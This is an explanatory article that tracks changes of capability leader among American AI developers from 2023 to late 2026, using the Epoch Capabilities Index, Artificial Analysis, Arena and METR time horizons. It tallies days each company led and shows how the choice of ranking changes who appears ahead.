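# How often the lead has changed among American AI developers, and how many stay close to it

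## The five developers and how a capability lead is measured

Since 2023, the lead in AI capability has passed between three American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more, xAI and Meta, have at times been close behind. All five build large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out long pieces of work. Outsiders compare these models by their test scores. The record of scores is now long enough that some people use it to forecast that perhaps no company will stay far ahead, on the grounds that none has so far.

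The *frontier* at a given date is the highest capability score that any publicly scored model has reached. A developer's *lead* is the distance, in points or in months, between its best model and the next developer's best model. A *change of leader* happens when the top model comes from a different developer than before, so OpenAI beating its own GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 does not count. A *near-peer* is a developer whose best public model is within a certain number of months of the frontier. That number has to be stated each time the term is used, because limits of three and twelve months can produce very different lists.

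### The developers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a commercial arm to raise money, with Microsoft as the largest early backer. Its main models are named GPT, and it also released the "o" models of 2024 and 2025, such as o1 and o3.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in it, so Google owns part of a rival. By November 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

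DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based in California, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. The lab still has its headquarters in London, but it can be counted as American because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent, which supplies its money, chips and data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, lists the lab under both the United Kingdom and the United States in the table in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but under the United States alone in a later table. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also plots Gemini 3 Pro among the top American models.

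Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. Its models are called Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for its AI work largely with advertising income. Its main model family was Llama until 2025, and since April 2026 it has released models under the name Muse.

### Four ways to score a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Any single benchmark has a short useful life. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, and at either end it cannot separate a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that a model's score on a benchmark follows

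score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it scores about 88%.

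Nobody observes C or D directly. Ho and colleagues began with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had scores for only 1,324 of the roughly 6,800 possible pairs. They then used a program to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced the known scores. Because the tests overlap, the fit can rank two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. The index now draws on more than 50 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four results before it scores a model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

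This method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The leader can therefore depend on the subject. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the ECI, with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, it also set a record in mathematics. But it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

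Some of the scores come from the developers, who can pick flattering results or tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but concedes that tuning remains a problem. A model that does well on benchmarks may also still be unable to do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Google DeepMind, one of the five developers, funded the paper underlying the ECI, and two DeepMind researchers co-authored it. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product over which it has full rights.

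The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a benchmarking firm, is a simpler measure that takes a weighted average of a small set of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which has nine tests, on October 27. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each carry a quarter of the weight. One of the heaviest tests, at 15%, measures whether a maintainer would accept a model's changes to real software projects. Private questions or held-out answers account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test.

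Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, and much of that increase came from the change in tests. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time. Scores also depend on how much effort a model is set to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much.

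Both indices rely mainly on tasks with set marking rules, while the Arena, a public website, relies on visitors' preferences. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A chess-style formula turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the standard chess scale, a model rated 200 points higher wins about three votes in four, and one rated 22 points higher wins about 53 in 100. Stanford HAI found that 22 points separated the best models of four companies in March 2026: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. In early 2023, OpenAI had led Google by 205 points.

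An Arena vote records which answer a person preferred, and on a hard problem the voter may be unable to tell which answer is right. Stanford HAI also describes research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test model variants privately and that extra data from the site improves results on Arena-style tests. The choice of measure can greatly change a company's rank. In March 2026, OpenAI came last of the four companies on the Arena but was first on the ECI throughout the month.

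METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task in three collections, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two hours. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer,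 according to Newsroom America. The post that presents the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

Those tasks are mostly software, and the horizon varies enormously by subject. For visual work on a computer it was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, according to a note by METR (2026), which also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The time horizon also has an error of about a factor of two in each direction, and METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or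 20% above the previous best. The measure therefore can't settle close calls about who leads. The ECI is better for that because it puts dated models from all five developers on one scale going back to 2023, although its scores also have wide margins and shift a little when Epoch refits the index.

### From points to months

A gap in ECI points is hard to picture, but there are two common ways to convert it into time. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 157.12, which is 5.36 points below the frontier on that date, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.48.

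One way is to divide the gap by the speed of the frontier. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. So:

(162.48 − 157.12) ÷ 14 = 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

Ho and colleagues used the same logic in 2025. On their paper's raw scale, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which put the developers of those models a few months apart.

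The alternative is to look up when the frontier first passed the follower's score. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex raised the frontier to 156.22, just below Gemini 3.7 Flash's score. GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score on March 5 with 158.55. From March 5 to August 13 is 161 days, or about 5.3 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, used this method to measure the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity and found it to be six to seven months.

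The two methods give similar answers here, but they can differ. The frontier rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the look-up date sharply. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had scored 156.2, less than a point below its actual score, its lag would have been measured from February 5 and come to 6.2 months, while the division would have given 5.4. The methods would also diverge if neither company released anything for three months, because the look-up lag would grow by three months and the divided lag would stay the same.

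Division also has a weakness, because the result depends on the growth rate. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 5.36 points would have equaled nearly 11 months. The rate is also an average, so any one developer may improve faster or slower.

A short lag can still mean a sizable difference in what the models can do. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon. If that still held in August 2026, a model about five months behind the leader could manage tasks only about half as long as the leader could.

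### The argument from the record

The forecast that many people draw from this history has four steps:

1. The lead changes hands often.
2. Several developers stay within months of it.
3. The causes of that closeness will last.
4. So no one developer will come to hold far stronger AI than the others.

Published scores allow a rough test of the claims about how often the lead changes and how many developers stay close to it. These claims are separate. Two companies could trade the lead every few weeks while everyone else was two years behind, or one company could stay four months ahead of five close rivals for a decade.

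The argument depends mostly on the claim that whatever keeps the developers close will last, and the scores are little help in judging that claim. Developers may be close because methods spread quickly and several companies can get similar chips and money. This is *structural parity*, and it ought to persist. Or they may be close because of *temporary conditions*, such as easy financing or research that people still mainly do themselves, which could end within a few years. Either explanation would have produced much the same scores so far.

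Even if the causes of the closeness last, the conclusion would not quite follow, because "far stronger" refers to capability, while closeness is usually measured in months. A five-month lag equaled 2.5 ECI points at the pace of progress before September 2024 and equals nearly 6 at the pace since. If progress speeds up again, rivals could stay the same number of months apart while the capability gap between their models grew. The scores also cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI, for instance, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. A developer could therefore pull well ahead in-house before any public index showed it.

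## How often the lead changed hands, 2023 to 2026

Between March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and September 1, 2026, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands nine times. Every change involved OpenAI, which lost the lead to Anthropic three times and to Google DeepMind twice, and regained it four times.

Most of the scores in this chronology are retrospective and come from a table that Epoch AI built from its data of September 1, 2026. Epoch only launched the index in 2025, and each refit moves old scores slightly, so people in 2023 or 2024 may have had a different view of who was ahead.

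### GPT-4 and its first challengers

GPT-4 scored 126.19. It could read images as well as text, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a mock bar exam. No other developer came close in 2023. The best score outside OpenAI was 121.07, for Anthropic's Claude Instant. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Pro reached 116.93 in December, and Meta's best model of the year, Llama 2-70B, scored 113.57.

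GPT-4 kept the lead for so long partly because OpenAI itself released nothing that scored higher in that period. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor, scored 125.98, just below the original.

Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 on February 29, 2024, with a score of 126.51. It was the largest of three models that Anthropic introduced together, the first Claude models to accept images. Its score was more than five points above Anthropic's best of 2023, but only 0.32 points above GPT-4's. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two models overlap, at 122.1 to 128.9 for Opus and 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have been the better model. If it was, OpenAI's first lead lasted until June 2024, or 464 days. The February 29 date comes from the model's version name, and Anthropic announced the model on March 4.

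OpenAI retook the lead after 40 days, when an updated GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.61 on April 9, 1.10 points more than Opus. GPT-4o scored another 1.19 points higher on May 13. OpenAI had trained it on text, images and sound together, so people could speak to it without separate programs to turn speech into text and back.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead for Anthropic on June 20, 2024, with a score of 130.00, 1.20 points above GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model. Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's price tiers, but the new version also beat Claude 3 Opus, which cost five times as much to use. The previous Sonnet, less than four months older, had scored 119.83, so the tier gained ten points at a time when the frontier had risen by less than four points in 15 months. Much of the improvement was in programming. In Anthropic's own test of fixing and extending software, the new Sonnet solved 64% of the problems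 and Opus 38%. Anthropic kept the lead for 84 days.

### The jump to reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and their answers improved when they spent more time on a problem. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

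o1-mini, the smaller of the two models, took the lead with 136.64 points against 135.77 for o1-preview. OpenAI had tuned it for mathematics and code. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.64 points, by far the largest margin at any change of leader in the table. The full o1 followed on December 17 with 142.67, 6.03 points above o1-mini. The top score rose by 12.67 points in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than three times as much as in the 15 months before it.

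Reasoning may not explain the whole change of pace. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress became 90% faster, and its best estimate for when this happened was April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That spring's gains came from two versions of GPT-4 and a mid-tier Claude, none of which was a reasoning model. But the two largest jumps came with the reasoning models o1-mini and o1.

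The full o1 led for 98 days. Other developers had their own reasoning models within weeks, and by late February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than a point behind, with a score of 141.80.

### Google's two short leads

Google DeepMind first took the lead on March 25, 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.63 and beat o1 by 1.96 points. Google's previous best model, an experimental reasoning version of the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, had scored 136.19. Google had now built reasoning into its main model and gained more than eight points in about two months. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, five times o1's limit.

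Epoch's September table dates Google's model to March 31. But Epoch also gives o1's lead as 98 days, which implies that it ended on March 25, the day Google launched its model. Using the March 31 date would shorten Google's lead from 22 days to 16.

OpenAI retook the lead with o3 on April 16, by 2.43 points. It could search the web, run code and work with images while reasoning. OpenAI had shown results from an early version on December 20, 2024, three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google may never have been ahead of OpenAI's internal models.

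OpenAI then led for 216 days, its longest lead since GPT-4's, and raised its own record three times. GPT-5, which combined quick answers and slow reasoning in one product, added 2.49 points in August. o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, versions that use more computing on each question, each added less than half a point.

Gemini 3 Pro ended that run on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.06. Its margin over GPT-5 Pro was 2.77 points, the widest by which Anthropic or Google has overtaken OpenAI in the table. Gemini 3 Pro also scored more than seven points higher than the last Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and entered the table in second place. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (93% to 86%), but worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software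 bugs to fix (73% to 77%).

Google's second lead lasted 23 days, almost exactly as long as its first. It ended on December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro passed Gemini 3 Pro by 2.01 points. Mathematics was one of the GPT-5.2 family's strengths. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 32% for the standard version on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, compared with 20% for GPT-5 Pro.

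OpenAI nearly lost the lead again on February 5, 2026, when it and Anthropic both released models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 and missed GPT-5.2 Pro's record by 0.09 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming, scored 156.22 in the September table. In the slightly older data behind Epoch's study of how long leads last, Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro by 155.55 to 154.72, so Anthropic would have taken the lead if OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex even a day later. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record by 2.33 points in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it by another 3.16 in April.

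### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic returned to the top on June 9, 2026, after almost 21 months out of the lead. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48, 0.77 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro. At the time, Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, ProPakistani reported. Epoch's study of leads, which used older scores, had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.29 points.

Claude Fable 5 outscored Anthropic's earlier models by much more than it outscored OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.8, released only 12 days earlier, had scored 157.73. The improvement was especially visible in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the new model scored 88% on the hardest tier, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5 and less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

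Fable 5 also had an unusual safeguard. When Anthropic's filters flagged a request as risky, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Developers using the API received a refusal for flagged requests unless they turned this fallback on.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two ways testers could handle Fable 5's refusals. They could count a refusal as a failure, which penalized the model for caution, or they could allow the fallback to Opus 4.8, which meant partly measuring that model instead. The fallback took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. Either choice would tend to make Fable 5 look weaker than it was, and because its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point, a few such tasks matter. Outsiders could not score a related model, Claude Mythos 5,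 because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

OpenAI did not recover the lead that summer. Its GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, scored 161.06 and fell 1.42 points short.

### How long one model stays on top

For each model that beat all earlier ones on release, Epoch AI counted the days until the next model did the same. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini, 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61 for GPT-5 and 58 for o3-pro. Epoch counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

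Epoch notes that its study counts any increase in the score as a new lead, however small, and that some leads ended on differences well within the margin of error. Several leads would have been moderately longer if Epoch had required a statistically clear difference. The public index also has no scores for models from before 2023, so GPT-4's record applies only to the period since then, though Epoch thinks it unlikely, based on provisional scores, that an earlier model led for longer.

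A larger problem arises when people use these figures to judge competition between companies, because a model can lose the lead to another from the same company. Five of the six longest-leading models are OpenAI's, and three of those five lost the lead to another OpenAI model: o1-mini to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. In those cases, the length of the lead reflects how often OpenAI released new models. A company that improves its own record every six weeks will have six-week leads on this measure even if its nearest rival is years behind.

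The technology news site The Decoder wrote in its article on the study, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus. Seventeen is the number of models, though most readers would take the phrase to mean 17 changes between companies.

### Counting developers instead of models

Epoch's September table makes it possible to redo the count by developer. It lists 23 record-setting models in two series, 10 without reasoning and 13 with it. Five of the first group, from the Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024 to GPT-4.5, came out after o1-mini and scored below the best reasoning model of the day, so they never led overall. That leaves 18 models: GPT-4 and 17 successors. (These are not quite the same 17 as in Epoch's study, which did not have Claude Fable 5 in the lead.)

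Eight of the 17 models came from OpenAI and beat another OpenAI model: GPT-4o, o1, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The other nine beat a different developer's model, so the lead changed hands nine times.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | ECI | Points above the previous best | Days the developer then led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | (start) | 352 |
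| Feb 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| Apr 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 72 |
| Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 | 194 |
| Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.63 | 1.96 | 22 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 216 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
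| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 180 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | 84 (to Sep 1) |

Adding up the last column gives each developer's time in the lead:

- OpenAI: 352 + 72 + 194 + 216 + 180 = 1,014 days, or 80%
- Anthropic: 40 + 84 + 84 = 208 days, or 16%
- Google DeepMind: 22 + 23 = 45 days, or 4%

Meta and xAI led on none of the 1,267 days counted. Meta came within 1.03 points of the top in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, and xAI came within 0.60 points a year later with Grok 4.

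GPT-4's first year accounts for much of OpenAI's total, but the order is the same without it. From February 29, 2024, OpenAI led on 72% of days, Anthropic on 23% and Google DeepMind on 5%. The result depends more on how Claude Fable 5 is ranked. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, Claude Fable 5's 84 days in the lead belong to OpenAI, whose share of the whole period rises to 87%.

Developers also hold the lead for longer than models do. The eight leads that began after GPT-4's and had ended by September 2026 lasted a median of 78 days. OpenAI's four lasted between 72 and 216 days, and three of them were about six months or longer. The four held by Anthropic and Google lasted between 22 and 84 days.

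The first step of the argument from the record, that the lead changes hands often, is true in one sense, since it changed every four to five months on average. But OpenAI led on four out of five days from March 2023 through mid-2026, and two other companies passed it for a few weeks at a time.

### Since September 2026

That pattern weakened in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed it by two points later that month, the tenth change of leader. By then Anthropic had led for more than 84 days, longer than any earlier lead by a company other than OpenAI.

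OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's internal data suggest that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had improved a lot. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, read the values off a chart of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. GPT-4 was at about 0.91 and GPT-5.3 Codex, almost three years later, at about 0.87. GPT-6 Astra reached about 0.78 within the same year. Because the measure leaves out gains from reasoning, the smaller improvement before Astra is consistent with OpenAI's leads of 2024 and 2025 having owed much to reasoning. Astra also had a far better base model.

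Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 brought the eleventh change in the lead. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives its release date as November 9, and Mantell and Stewart reported a record score of 174. Epoch's September trend line had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was just below the top of the range.

The eight points between Astra's 166 and Fable's 174 may overstate the gain, because Epoch changed its method in between. On November 4 it moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines starting assumptions with the observed scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the change. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the new index depends on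 how it treats perfect scores. On an S-shaped curve, a score of exactly 100% would imply infinite capability, so it has to be counted as slightly lower. With α at 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. This mainly affects the strongest models, because they get the perfect scores. By mid-November the best result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was 100%.

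OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then made the leader hard to identify. On November 17, a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described it and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index. On November 26, Parekh scored both companies at about 174 and called the frontier a two-horse race. A tie doesn't count as a change of leader. Google's Gemini 4 had not reached the top by then.

Globaia, an organization that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 lead changes between developers by November 2026, compared with 11 here. The refits probably explain the difference. Globaia's version of the index has GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in September, and shifts of that size can create or erase a narrow lead. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the September table and one point behind in November.

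For the same reason, the exact count of days stops on September 1. Roughly extending it to November 26 barely changes the result. With the tied days credited to Anthropic, OpenAI's share would be between 78% and 80%, depending on when in September Astra came out.

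## What a change of leader shows about relative ability

When developers take turns at the top of an index, that is weaker evidence than it appears that they are about equally good. Other rankings often had a different leader, and many of the margins were smaller than the measurement error. A developer that is always behind in ability can also take the lead if it releases a model at the right moment.

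### Different rankings, different leaders

The count of nine changes up to September 2026 depends on the ECI. On several dates, another well-known ranking had a different company in first place:

| Date | First on the ECI | First on other rankings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | Arena: Grok 3 (xAI) |
| Late July 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | METR time horizon and Artificial Analysis: Grok 4 (xAI) |
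| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | METR time horizon and Artificial Analysis: Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Arena: a Claude model (Anthropic) |
| Early November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Arena and Artificial Analysis: Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| Mid-November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, about level | Artificial Analysis: Claude Fable 5.2; Arena: Gemini 4 Carbon |

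xAI has never led on the ECI, but it has led all three of the others. In February 2025 an early version of Grok 3 went straight to first place on the Arena and became the first model to pass 1,400 there. On the ECI, Grok 3 scored 139.07, which is 3.60 points below o1.

In July 2025, Grok 4 topped the Artificial Analysis index and also had the longest time horizon that METR had published, at 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, according to *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts. METR added Grok 4 to its results on July 20 and GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, on August 6, so xAI led for 17 days. Even that lead is doubtful, because METR's original paper puts o3 at around 110 minutes, the same as Grok 4, and at an 80% success rate o3 and Claude Opus 4 were ahead of Grok 4, with 20 minutes each.

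In a similar case, Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the ECI record in February 2026 but took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported this before Artificial Analysis had finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex. METR measured both models that month, and Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon, at about 14 and a half hours.

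Benchmarks mostly agree, despite these disagreements. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Much of that agreement probably comes from the wide range of ability among the models, because a model released two years after another will score higher on almost any test. The best models at any one date are much closer in ability, so a modest disagreement between tests can change which one ranks first.

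### September to November 2026

On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to an Artificial Analysis summary that Willison (2026) quoted that day. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. Six days later, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index twice, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

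Artificial Analysis (2026) made the first revision on September 4. It dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly mastered, and added two tests of office work. One of them, AA-Briefcase, sets projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. The company also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

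In the second revision, Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test with a broader test of business software and moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line. Astra came first on both new tests. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew to six points, and Muse Spark 1.3 was now five points behind Astra.

The weights also mattered. In June, the heaviest test in the index was GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, which Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted at 20%. Claude Fable 5 led it by a wide margin, and Astra later did worse on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. After the September revisions, GDPval-AA counted for only 10%. In the new version, Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 41 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. At a weight of 5%, that difference added about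 two index points to Astra's lead. Its 19-point advantage on Terminal-Bench, at a weight of 10%, added about two more.

Artificial Analysis had planned these changes for months and had held some back to keep the index stable during major launches. The new version may also be the better measure. On the ECI, Lee put Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and two above Fable 5.1, so the older Artificial Analysis version was the outlier. But reasonable people could have chosen either set of tests, and the choice determined whether Anthropic was clearly ahead or tied. The tied scores also don't account for cost. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so Astra would probably have ranked first at a fixed budget.

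A revision of the index had reordered the top three models once before. On version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to AIgazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*. On version 4.0, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude 49 and Gemini 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google fell from joint first to third, although the models were the same.

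Version 5 followed on October 27, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 and Astra second at 57. Artificial Analysis found that six models from five developers each led at least one of the nine tests. Anthropic's models led four and OpenAI's led two, while Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led one each. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench but was 12 points behind the leader overall.

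By November 8, Google had taken the lead. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5, which had gained a point since October in a minor update to the index. Gemini 4 Carbon also led the Arena. GPT-6 Astra was third on the index and 36th on the Arena, but still held the record on the ECI.

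Google's lead on the Artificial Analysis index lasted less than three weeks. By November 17 Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The new Astra scored about 62, five points higher than the old one.

On these dates, OpenAI never held first place alone on the Artificial Analysis index, while Google never held it on the ECI. Both indices covered the same companies over the same ten weeks.

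Even a single website can rank the same models differently on different boards. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, published the Arena's results for November 16 to 22. Gemini 4 Carbon led the main board, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. But Fable 5.2 was first on the board for web design and far ahead of every other developer's model on the board for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

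GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new set of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They thought Astra was bad at software engineering, even though it ranked first overall. So in late November 2026, someone could have called Anthropic, Google or OpenAI the leader and cited a serious ranking in support.

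### Whether the ECI underrates Claude

Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI to find the weighted sums of test scores that account for the most variation between models. The largest component, which covers about half of the variation, gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general ability.

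The second component is much smaller, and Epoch calls its statistical significance borderline. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively weak at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

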